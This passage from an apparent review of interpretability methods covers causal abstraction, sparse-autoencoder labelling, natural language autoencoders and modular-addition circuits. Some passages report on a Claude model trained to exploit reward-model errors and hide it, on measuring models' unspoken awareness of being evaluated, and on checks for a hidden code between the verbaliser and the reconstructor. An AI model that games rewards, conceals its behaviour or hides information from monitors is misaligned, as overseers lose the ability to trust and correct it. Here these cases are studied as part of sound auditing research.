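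The researchers chose these elements from a graph for a single sentence, which may explain much of the difference. For a war that began in 1711, an element that promotes every number above 12 has almost the same effect as one that compares the two years. Researchers can distinguish these roles only by testing other starting years. Combining results from many sentences might have removed the distracting elements and recovered something closer to the known circuit. The researchers also measured each element's effect in isolation, although several elements may perform the comparison together. This case gives some reason for caution about graphs from a single prompt when, unlike here, nobody knows the answer in advance.

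### Matching a network to an algorithm

Swapping Texas for California is an informal version of a test that researchers can apply to any proposed algorithm. The test is based on the idea of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if matching interventions on the two always have matching effects. Researchers usually test this with interventions that use values from other inputs.

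Suppose the algorithm has an intermediate variable v, such as the state a city is in. Researchers also need an alignment map φ, an invertible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for v. They then take two inputs, x and x′.

1. They run the algorithm on x, but give v the value that it has for x′.
2. They run the network on both inputs and use φ to rewrite the two activations. In the list for x, they replace the coordinates for v with those from x′.
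3. They use φ in reverse to turn the altered list back into an activation, and let the network finish its computation.
4. They compare the network's output with the algorithm's.

The algorithm passes if, for every x and x′,

N(x, v ← x′) = A(x, v ← x′),

where N is the network's output and A is the algorithm's. If the algorithm has several variables, the outputs must also agree when researchers change any combination of them. In practice they test a sample and report the share of cases that agree. They usually search for φ by training it to make that share as high as possible, and usually require it to be a rotation, so that each variable corresponds to certain directions in the activations.

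The definition does not require φ to be a rotation or otherwise simple. Without such a limit, passing the test is almost no evidence of which algorithm a network uses. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if φ is unrestricted, then under fairly weak assumptions every algorithm that solves the same task as a network is a causal abstraction of that network, in the version of the test described above.

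To see why, imagine a network that has memorised the state capital for each city and never represents states at all. The algorithm first finds the state and then looks up its capital. A suitable map works like this:

- Every prompt produces a different activation. The map can therefore give each prompt a list of coordinates in which any single coordinate is enough to identify the prompt. The coordinate that stands for the state then determines the state, since anyone who knows that the prompt is about Dallas can work out that the state is Texas.
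- Moving the state coordinate from the Oakland prompt into the list for Dallas creates a mixed list that no prompt produces. Nothing so far determines which activation this list should correspond to.
- The map can therefore assign it an activation from which the network will answer "Sacramento". There are infinitely many of these, because a small enough change to such an activation leaves the answer the same, so there is always an unused one.
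- The map does the same for every other mixed list.

The network now passes every test, although it does not represent states. The map encodes the fact that Sacramento is the capital of California and supplies the right answer whenever someone intervenes.

The proof makes four assumptions: there are no more possible inputs than whole numbers, which is true of text; different inputs always produce different activations; every layer has, for each possible answer, some activation that leads to it; and the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues think these assumptions are reasonable for language models, though the second and third can fail. They also proved that a transformer with random weights almost certainly gives different inputs different activations, if one ignores rounding.

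Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that cannot do the task, which was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name, "Juana". The researchers used a flexible, nonlinear map to match an algorithm for this task perfectly to Pythia language models with random weights. These models had learned nothing about names or sentences, so the map must have learned to do the task itself.

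In a smaller network that compares pairs of inputs, linear maps worked well in the early layers and badly in the third, which seemed to show where the network kept its intermediate results. Nonlinear maps gave nearly perfect agreement in every layer, which removed this apparent evidence about location.

### What can rule out a false match

One remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In the experiment with names, the success of linear maps rose during training roughly as fast as the model learned the task, whereas a flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps. They also found that linear maps sometimes did better than the model, so linear maps may also learn some of the task themselves.

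The restriction to linear maps would be a mistake if models stored important variables nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports examples of this in small recurrent networks but no known case in a pretrained large language model, so researchers may have missed little so far because of the restriction. The paper also notes that some neuroscientists consider even arbitrary linear maps too permissive for comparing models with brains.

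*Parasite Features* (2026) supports that worry by showing that some linear maps can link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable researchers are looking for. In one experiment, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural, which it does not do in English. More flexible maps make such false pathways more likely. However, finding a false pathway does not prove that the real variable is absent, because the model might store it in another form.

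Testing the map on inputs unlike those used to train it is probably a better safeguard. The map in the proof needs complete information about the network and every input, so it is an extreme case of overfitting. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, it failed. A map that had found a real variable for the order of the names should have worked for both sets. But the flexible maps worked on new sentences that used names from the training set, so success on held-out data is weak evidence that a map has found a real variable unless the new data differ in a relevant way.

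Researchers can also report how complicated a map has to be to succeed. If a simple map works for a trained network and only a very complicated one works for the same network with random weights, training has probably produced something that resembles the algorithm. But researchers have no agreed rule for how much extra accuracy justifies a more complicated map, and a similar dispute about probes ended without one.

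The Dallas experiment has an advantage here that does not depend on such a rule. Lindsey and colleagues did not train their transcoder to make the model behave as if it found the state first, and they labelled and grouped its elements before measuring the effects of the interventions. The elements for California were therefore not trained to produce "Sacramento" when swapped in. The researchers did choose how strongly to intervene, and they typically used the layer where the effect was largest. These choices could make a weak effect look strong, but they would not easily make an unrelated group of elements produce the capital of the right state.

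## Whether people can understand the parts

An SAE with millions of elements needs millions of descriptions, so researchers have language models write nearly all of them and usually check them too. Much of the evidence for the readability premise therefore consists of automated scores. These scores are easy to misread because a part can be easy to understand despite a bad label, and even an accurate label can reveal nothing that the network has learned.

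### How a part gets its label

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical procedure for labelling an SAE element:

1. They ran a language model on a large amount of text and collected up to 15 of the passages that activated the element most strongly.
2. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read these passages and write a short description, such as "math expressions".
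3. They put together 100 test passages: 50 that activated the element at various strengths and 50 random ones that did not.
4. They gave the description and the test passages to a second copy of GPT-4o-mini, which predicted whether each passage activated the element. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing would give about 0.5.

This is called detection scoring. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes two alternatives. In "fuzzing", the judge sees passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens activated the element. In simulation, the judge predicts how strongly the element activates at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Simulation takes much more compute.

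The same label can do well on one test and badly on another. Imagine an element with these activations:

| Topic of the passage | Share of the passages that activate the element | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 10% | 10 |
| Other board games | 30% | 4 |
| Other contests, such as elections | 60% | 2 |

The 15 passages that activate the element most strongly are all about chess, so the element gets the label "chess". If the 50 active test passages are also among the strongest, the judge classifies every test passage correctly. If they come from the whole range of activation strengths, only 5 of them are about chess. The judge accepts those 5 and correctly rejects the 50 random passages but misses the other 45 active ones, for a score of 0.55, which is barely better than guessing. On the same 100 passages, a judge who predicts a strength of 10 for chess and 0 for everything else gets a correlation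 of about 0.80 with the actual strengths, because the few strong activations have the most influence on the correlation.

Which score matters depends on what the label is for. Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence came from its most extreme activations. If the same is true of this element, "chess" may be a fair summary of what it contributes to the output. But if someone uses the element to detect chess, nine out of ten detections will be false.

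Detection scores also look better than they should because half the test passages activate the element, whereas most elements are rarely active. Suppose an element is active on one passage in a thousand in ordinary text, and the judge correctly classifies 90 per cent of both active and inactive passages. The score is 0.90, but in ordinary text fewer than 1 per cent of the passages the judge picks out would activate the element, because it would also wrongly pick out 10 per cent of the far more numerous inactive passages.

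### Labels that mislead

People who read the passages themselves can also be misled. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied single entries of the vector that BERT's last layer computes for a sentence. They call these entries neurons, although they are not in an MLP layer. For each entry, they ranked sentences from four collections of text by how strongly each sentence activated it. For entry 221, the top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, the top sentences from one set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, and the top sentences from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

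The entries averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four collections. Two annotators also looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were top sentences and which were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for single entries and 82 per cent of those for random directions, compared with 14 per cent of the sets of random sentences.

BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are often close together and have something in common. The direction need not represent what they share. The four collections occupy different regions of the space, so the sentences furthest along the same direction differ between collections and may have something else in common.

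So a clear pattern in the top ten sentences is almost no evidence that a direction is one of the model's own parts. The experiment is weaker evidence against neurons in MLP layers or SAE elements, because there was little reason to expect single entries of the vectors it used to mean anything. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons which promote a particular next token are less prone to the illusion. The paper also uses varied text from The Pile, and each neuron's top passages came from at least two of The Pile's component datasets. Varied text should help, but it cannot show how a neuron responds to text missing from the collection.

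More recent labels can still be wrong. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, which have about 32,000 elements per layer and labels written by an OpenAI model. One element in layer 29 is labelled "references to coffee" but activates on the token "coff", including in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words such as "casket". This is good evidence that the element represents the spelling, because suppressing the concept of a coffin should have affected "casket" too.

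They found other mismatches:

- An element labelled as being about Morocco also responds to "morsel" and "morals".
- An element labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" responds to what follows "cup of" or "drank", even if that is "poison", but not to "coffee" alone.
- An element labelled as being about climate change is active on 96.67 per cent of tokens.

These examples do not show how often labels are wrong, because Ronge and colleagues chose them. The same study found several labels that worked. One was for a different coffee element, which responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese.

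Ronge and colleagues think that elements that respond to strings of letters undermine the claim that SAEs extract human concepts. This seems too strong an objection to readability, because "words containing 'coff'" is easy to understand. That element's label was wrong, but a better procedure could have corrected it. The climate change element is more worrying because it is active almost all the time, and no short description obviously fits it. Its label may describe only its strongest activations, as with "chess" in the example above.

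Labels can also be too vague to tell similar elements apart. Layer 18 has five elements with labels that mention coffee, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". Ronge and colleagues wrote a list of ten terms to suit each label and measured how strongly all five elements responded to each list, relative to each element's maximum. The element with the matching label responded most strongly for only two of the five lists. Detection scoring would not reveal this problem because it uses random passages for comparison. In a harder test, the judge would have to distinguish an element's passages from those of its closest neighbours.

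### Readable elements in untrained networks

Even an accurate label may describe something that the network never learned. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. They labelled 100 elements from each SAE and scored the labels mainly by fuzzing. The scores for the random networks were often close to those for the trained ones, especially in the larger models.

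A random network can produce readable elements because its input already has structure. Each token starts with its own vector, and random layers scramble that vector in much the same way every time, so the token "tasks" is still recognisable several layers later. An SAE can pick it out, and a judge can easily predict where "tasks" appears. When Heap and colleagues instead gave a token a new random vector each time it occurred, the scores fell to near chance. The scores therefore detect structure, but they can't show whether it came from training.

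The elements from random and trained networks differed more than their scores did. In random networks, most elements were active on only one or a few tokens, such as "trainers" or "papers". In trained networks, elements in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. Some of these, such as one that responded to phrases about economic development, still had labels that scored well. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that average scores are a poor test of whether an SAE has found learned features, but they do not claim that SAEs fail to find any. Researchers could report how many different tokens activate each element alongside its score, although an element that responds to many tokens does not necessarily represent an abstract concept.

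Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the language model trained and made part of the SAE random. In one version, they required each element's output direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a random starting direction. On Google's Gemma 2 2B, this SAE's labels scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. They conclude that high scores do not guarantee that an SAE has found meaningful features.

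That conclusion is right, but the comparison is less damning than it looks. An element's label depends on when the element is active, which the encoder determines, and training was free to adjust the encoder. The limit on the output directions was also fairly loose. For example, adding 0.8 times a random unit vector to 0.6 times a real feature's unit vector, perpendicular to the first, gives a direction that satisfies the rule and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues instead fixed the encoder's directions at random values, only about 30 per cent of elements scored above 0.7. So learning when an element should be active seems to matter a great deal for readability, even if learning its exact output direction does not.

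### Concepts that people may not have

Better labels would not help if a network used concepts that nobody could understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these alien concepts and distinguish them from concepts that are only unfamiliar. If AlphaFold relied on unknown chemistry, a chemist might learn it from good examples and explanations. An alien concept would affect the network's behaviour, but people could not understand it however much help they had.

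Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the readability premise the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and they give it a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a system that contains explanatory knowledge, given enough time, good explanations and aids to memory. In the weak form, they can understand most of the important behaviour. Both forms apply only to systems in some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define, so nobody can yet test either form precisely. They also give no arguments for the principle.

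Their account of generalisation suggests a reason to believe it. A network can handle new inputs only if it has picked up some regularity in its training data, and a regularity makes a shorter description of the data possible. Understanding often involves finding such a description, as when one equation replaces a long table of a pendulum's positions. But a description can be much shorter than the data and still be too long for a person to understand. For example, a rule with ten thousand exceptions is far shorter than the text of the internet, but nobody could keep it in mind.

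Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the physicist David Deutsch, also compare minds to computers. Any general-purpose computer can run any other's programs, given enough time and memory, and they suggest that any mind that can explain things at all may similarly be able to grasp any explanation. The analogy is suggestive, but people can already rerun any of a network's computations exactly without understanding them.

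The principle is also of little help with parts of a network that do not generalise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that models may memorise some answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb. People could perhaps understand each rule, but there may be no general algorithm behind the rules.

Explanatory Optimism may be wrong because networks learn from different data than people do, and far more of it, so they may group things in ways no person has had a reason to. But the lack of a name is weak evidence that a concept is alien, since people coin new words all the time. An element that nobody can label is not much better evidence, because the SAE may have merged two ordinary features or split one badly. Failed labels therefore cannot refute Explanatory Optimism unless researchers have independent evidence that the part is real. Nor is it enough to label many parts successfully, since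 those may be only the easy ones.

Ayonrinde has suggested methods for teaching people the concepts that networks use, in a companion paper. Detection scoring could be adapted to test whether the teaching worked. A person would study passages that do and do not activate a part, get feedback, and then predict its activity on new passages. Success would show that the person could recognise the concept, but not necessarily explain it, just as people can learn to tell two wines apart without knowing what makes them different. Recognition might be enough for someone who wants to know when a part will be active, but a scientist would usually want the explanation as well.

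### Describing an activation without listing its parts

A network's activations can be put into words by labelling their parts or by describing a whole activation in ordinary sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) motivates the second approach by pointing out that the outputs of SAEs and attribution graphs are still hard to interpret. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) set out the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

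1. Researchers record an activation h at one token in one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model.
2. They make two copies of the model. One copy, the verbaliser, receives h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, reads only z and tries to produce the original activation. It includes only the layers up to the one where h came from.
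3. Without preparation, the verbaliser writes nonsense. The researchers therefore have Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write down what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. They train both copies on these summaries, paired with the real activations.
4. They then train the two together to make ‖h − reconstruction(z)‖² small. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error, and a penalty discourages it from drifting too far from its earlier style.

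The preparation in step 3 typically explains 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations, and the joint training raises this to between 60 and 80 per cent.

This training doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, so the two copies could develop a private code that carried information in odd phrasing or the order of sentences. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

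On five tests where the researchers knew what an activation should contain, the descriptions also became more informative during training, although some gains were small. For example, accuracy on a classification test with Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent.

Researchers can also edit a description and see how the model's output changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the verbaliser's description of Opus 4.6's activation at the line break in the rabbit couplet, and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. When they added it strongly enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes, although the steering worked only about half the time.

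That edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steering in the same way made odd answers more common. This suggests that the descriptions captured something about why the model chose even numbers, at least in this artificial setting. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

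In the most convincing case, the method led to a discovery that the researchers could check without it. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the method's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, as if it had concluded that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

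### Plausible but false text

Descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model was reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. Statements were more often true when they concerned general themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. The rate of false statements stayed roughly the same throughout training.

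False details can survive because they can still reduce reconstruction error. Naming the wrong Korean source, for example, still indicates that the text is about Korean history, which helps the reconstructor produce the right activation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted statements one at a time, removing true ones harmed reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but removing false ones on a related subject harmed it more than removing unrelated ones. These differences were too noisy to reliably identify individual false statements.

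People can check a verbaliser's statement about the text by reading the text, but they can't check a statement about what the model believes that way. The verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so it might infer something from an activation that the original model had not inferred. For example, if the activation indicates an engineer, an affair and a threat of shutdown, the verbaliser might recognise a famous safety test and write that the model suspects a test, even if the original model did not.

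Fraser-Taliente and colleagues addressed this worry by measuring how often descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations mentioned being evaluated. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if any description mentioned it. By this measure, more than 5 per cent of responses showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never expressed it in words. In ordinary coding sessions the rate was 4 per cent, from two conversations about designing evaluations. The rate generally fell when researchers rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. It also rose when they steered the model towards awareness of being tested and fell when they steered it away.

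The steering results are better evidence than the others. Real conversations and realistic prompts also give the verbaliser fewer clues, so it would mention tests less often even if it were only guessing. Steering changes the model's activations while leaving the prompt the same, so a change in the descriptions is more likely to reflect a change inside the model. But the percentages do not measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using them only for comparisons.

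A similar difficulty arises in an experiment on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit known errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents that investigated this model with a natural language autoencoder could find the root cause of its behaviour without access to its training data, whereas adding an SAE did not reliably help. But the autoencoder's verbaliser, which describes activations in words, started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained what that model had learned about reward models. This makes the verbaliser useful to an auditor, though it also makes it harder to tell how much of a description came from the activation itself.

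The method avoids the problem of finding the right parts, but a description does not show which component of an activation led to a particular statement, or how the model computed it. The description may also omit information that does not fit into words, so alien concepts are as much of a problem here as for labels. Each activation takes about 500 tokens of text to describe, so describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

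### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to translate neurons' outputs into words, is a simpler way to read whole activations. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another changes slightly. Researchers compute Jacobians for an intermediate layer at many token positions and average them. The average is a single linear map that turns an activation from that layer into a list of words for the concepts it represents.

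Some positions give very noisy Jacobians, which distort the average. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens. It sorts a layer's activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster and combines the Jacobians using learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly serve to exclude clusters that give poor results. On Anthropic's tests, the new lens more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

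A fixed linear map has much less capacity than a language model to produce a plausible but false explanation. But it produces separate words, so it has the problem Chalmers raised about lists of concepts. If "test" and "user" both appear, they might reflect the possibility that the user is testing the model, or just a request for help with a test. A natural language autoencoder can produce a sentence that specifies which, but the sentence may be false.

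## What it takes to understand a whole model

A person could know what every part of a network stands for and still not understand the network. According to the assembly premise, they would understand it once they also grasped how the parts connect. Whether that is true depends on what understanding is. Philosophers of science have several accounts of understanding, which suggest different tests for it.

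### Accounts of understanding

Michael Strevens holds that understanding why something happens means grasping a correct explanation of it. This fits Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract. Kareem Khalifa holds that people understand something better when they know more of the explanations that bear on it and how these fit together, and when they have compared them with rival explanations as scientists do. Henk de Regt adds that the theory behind an explanation must be intelligible to the people who use it. One sign of this is being able to see roughly what follows from the theory without an exact calculation. A network's weights determine every output, but they fail this test because nobody can look at them and see roughly how a different prompt would change the answer.

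Daniel Wilkenfeld argues in *Understanding as Compression* (2019) that people understand something better the more they can compress information about it, as long as they can still get useful information back out. This account is attractive partly because researchers can measure the length of a description. Gauderis and colleagues propose judging explanations of networks by description length, but they admit that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power and so model people poorly.

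A zip file shows why a short description is not enough. Suppose someone adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 + 30 gives 17. A table of all the answers has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. A zip program can shrink this table without losing any information, partly by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier ones. But someone looking at the zipped file cannot tell what 100 + 30 gives, or how the table would differ if the divisor were 114. They would have to unzip it and work out the rule. Wilkenfeld can exclude the zip file because a person cannot readily get useful information out of it, but then length alone does not measure understanding.

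The rule is short and easy to use, but it would not explain a network that had learned the table, because it describes a pocket calculator equally well.

Other accounts look at what people can do with an explanation. Woodward thinks it should let them answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. For a network, these should include questions about changes to its internal parts, because someone with enough experience of a model's outputs may guess its response to a new prompt without knowing how it works. A harder test is whether someone can use an explanation to rebuild or repair a model. Olah and colleagues built a working part this way when they set the weights of a curve detector by hand. Training a language model does not pass this test, because it does not require an explanation of the model.

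### A network that adds by rotating

The small network that learned modular addition is probably the best place to try these tests, because researchers have studied it thoroughly. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on 30 per cent of the 12,769 sums. The network first memorised these. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to answer the other sums correctly too, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

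The method they found in the weights treats numbers as angles. Let w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency.

1. The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), which is a point on a circle at angle wa. It does the same for b.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two points to get the angle w(a + b). Nanda and colleagues explained this step with the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
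3. For each possible answer c, the output weights calculate cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. The network does this for five frequencies and adds up the results.

The network needs no separate step to take the remainder, because adding 113 to a number turns the angle through a whole number of circles. It does need several frequencies, because with only one, the right answer scores 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answers score cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. The network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answers, which are off by 16, score about 2.6.

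Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing parts of the network with what the account predicted. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency. Replacing their activations with the formula raised the loss by 3 per cent and left accuracy unchanged. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output seriously damaged performance, whereas removing everything except those frequencies reduced the loss by 70 per cent, so the parts of the output that the account left out were apparently doing slight harm.

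The explanation also let the researchers track the five frequencies during training. They found that the circular method took shape between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on new sums was still low. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers. Nobody could have seen this from the network's outputs alone, but the researchers still could not predict when the improvement would come.

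### What later work changed

The weak point was step 2. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called the method above the Clock and described a rival, the Pizza, in networks that add modulo 59. A Pizza network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The midpoint lies in the right direction to identify the sum, but its distance from the centre depends on how far apart a and b are, so the score for answer c becomes

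|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

If a and b are almost opposite each other, the first factor is close to zero and all the scores are too small to tell apart. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre, although the first pair sums to 8 and the second to 10.

The two methods should therefore fail in different ways. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a network with fixed, uniform attention, its accuracy fell to 33 per cent, and to zero for particular differences between a and b, as expected if the network used the Pizza. With three circles, which fail on different pairs, accuracy was 91 per cent. In a network with ordinary attention, the failures did not depend on the difference, which suggested that it used the Clock.

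In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues disagreed about the second network. They examined trained networks from the earlier study and hundreds of new ones, also with modulus 59. In networks with either kind of attention, the signals reaching the neurons formed the same filled-in disc, the shape that averaging produces. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". If that is also true of the original network with modulus 113, the 2023 account had the right frequencies and outputs but the wrong method for combining the inputs. Removing frequencies could not have exposed the mistake, because both methods use the same frequencies.

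Both accounts also described what the MLP layer produces, but not how its neurons produce it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained this for Pizza networks. If we leave out the factor that depends on a − b, a neuron with angle φ has an activation of ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)], and it contributes to answer c with a weight of cos(wc + 2φ). The neurons' angles are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so adding up their contributions is like adding up thin rectangles to find the area under a curve. That area is ⅔cos(w(a + b − c)), the score the network needs.

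Yip and colleagues also explained why their main network's outputs fitted the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula. The network's neurons carry a second, weaker wave at twice the main frequency. This wave strengthens the right answer when a and b are nearly opposite, where the Pizza method is weakest.

The accounts agree at a coarser level of description. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that each neuron responds to a group of possible answers, and that combining groups from several frequencies singles out the right one. They compare this to using the Chinese remainder theorem to identify a number from its remainders after several divisions. Their theory implies that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they confirmed this in trained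 networks over a wide range of moduli.

People understand the network very well by most of the tests. They can state how it works, predict what happens when they remove a circle, and replace most of its neurons with formulas. Yet the network does only one kind of sum, and researchers were still correcting a central step of the explanation nearly three years after the first account.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a finding by Feucht and colleagues that the language model Llama 3.1 8B uses the same addition mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month is six months after August. The mechanism is made of circles with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. Shared mechanisms like this make it easier to assemble an understanding of the whole model, because someone who understands one of them understands part of several behaviours.

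### Measuring understanding with proofs

Researchers can test the adding network on all 12,769 sums, but a language model has far too many possible inputs to test them all. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed that a good explanation should let researchers prove a network's accuracy with much less calculation than testing every input would take.

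They tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, and copies whatever it attends to. Someone who knows this can skip many cases. For example, one proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers, because in this architecture success on the right set of those sequences guarantees success on the rest.

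| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use all of it | 2 million | 70.2% |

Better understanding made shorter proofs possible, but the shorter proofs guaranteed less. The explanation leaves out small components of the network, and a proof has to assume that these do as much harm as they could. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was usually better for networks that matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats this as a general trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, in which a good explanation improves one without worsening the other.

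Having to assume that errors combine in the worst possible way is a serious obstacle to assembling explanations of a model's parts into an explanation of the whole. When Gross and colleagues simplified four matrices separately, each small error was harmless in practice. But they didn't know how the errors combined, so they had to assume the worst, which made their guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. Yip and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Their account of the MLP layer was off by 3 to 5 per cent when they checked every input, but with a short proof they could show only that the error was at most 48 to 70 per cent.

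*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) applies the idea to a small language model that writes children's stories. A crosscoder is a dictionary that covers several layers at once. The crosscoder's features alone gave no meaningful guarantee about the whole model, partly because several features usually affect the same neuron, whose nonlinear function makes their joint effect differ from the sum of their separate effects. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 10 per cent of the performance that the full set of features recovered. When training penalised such interactions, the figure rose to 63 per cent. A list of features can therefore leave out most of what matters about how they combine, though some sets of features are much easier than others to combine into an account of the whole model.

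A short proof is still only indirect evidence that a person understands anything, because a computer can easily run two million operations that nobody could follow.

### Systems that people can take apart

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon described the kind of system for which assembly works. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Temperatures even out quickly within a room and slowly between rooms. To predict a cubicle's temperature over the next few minutes, one can ignore the other rooms. Over several days, one needs only each room's average temperature. Simon called such systems nearly decomposable, meaning that their parts behave almost independently in the short run, and in the long run each part depends on the others only in aggregate. People can understand these systems one level at a time. Simon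 warned that complex systems without this structure might largely escape our understanding.

Simon thought evolution favours such systems because stable subassemblies survive interruptions. A watchmaker who builds a watch from finished modules loses little work when interrupted, while one who adds a thousand pieces one at a time may have to start again. This argument does not apply easily to neural networks, since training adjusts all the weights together and does not depend on half-finished parts surviving alone. The architecture does little to encourage near-decomposability either, because every layer can read from the same residual stream. If language models are nearly decomposable, that structure must have been learned during training.

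The evidence is mixed on whether groups of features work as units. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped a group of Texas features for a group of California features, the model named California's capital, so later parts of the model seem to have treated each state's features as a unit. But the crosscoder results suggest that a standard dictionary's features interact heavily inside the MLP layers.

David Marr's *Vision* (1982) separates three levels at which people can understand a system that processes information: what it calculates and why (the computational level), the representations and steps it uses (the algorithmic level), and how its physical parts carry out those steps (the implementational level). In the adding network, these are the remainder after dividing by 113, the points on circles, and the neurons that act like rectangles under a curve. The Clock and the Pizza differ at the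 algorithmic level.

Researchers knew the adding network's task before they looked inside, which told them what sort of algorithm to search for. They don't know what task most parts of a language model perform. The model as a whole predicts the next token, but that gives almost no idea of what a particular group of neurons in layer 20 is calculating.

### The microprocessor

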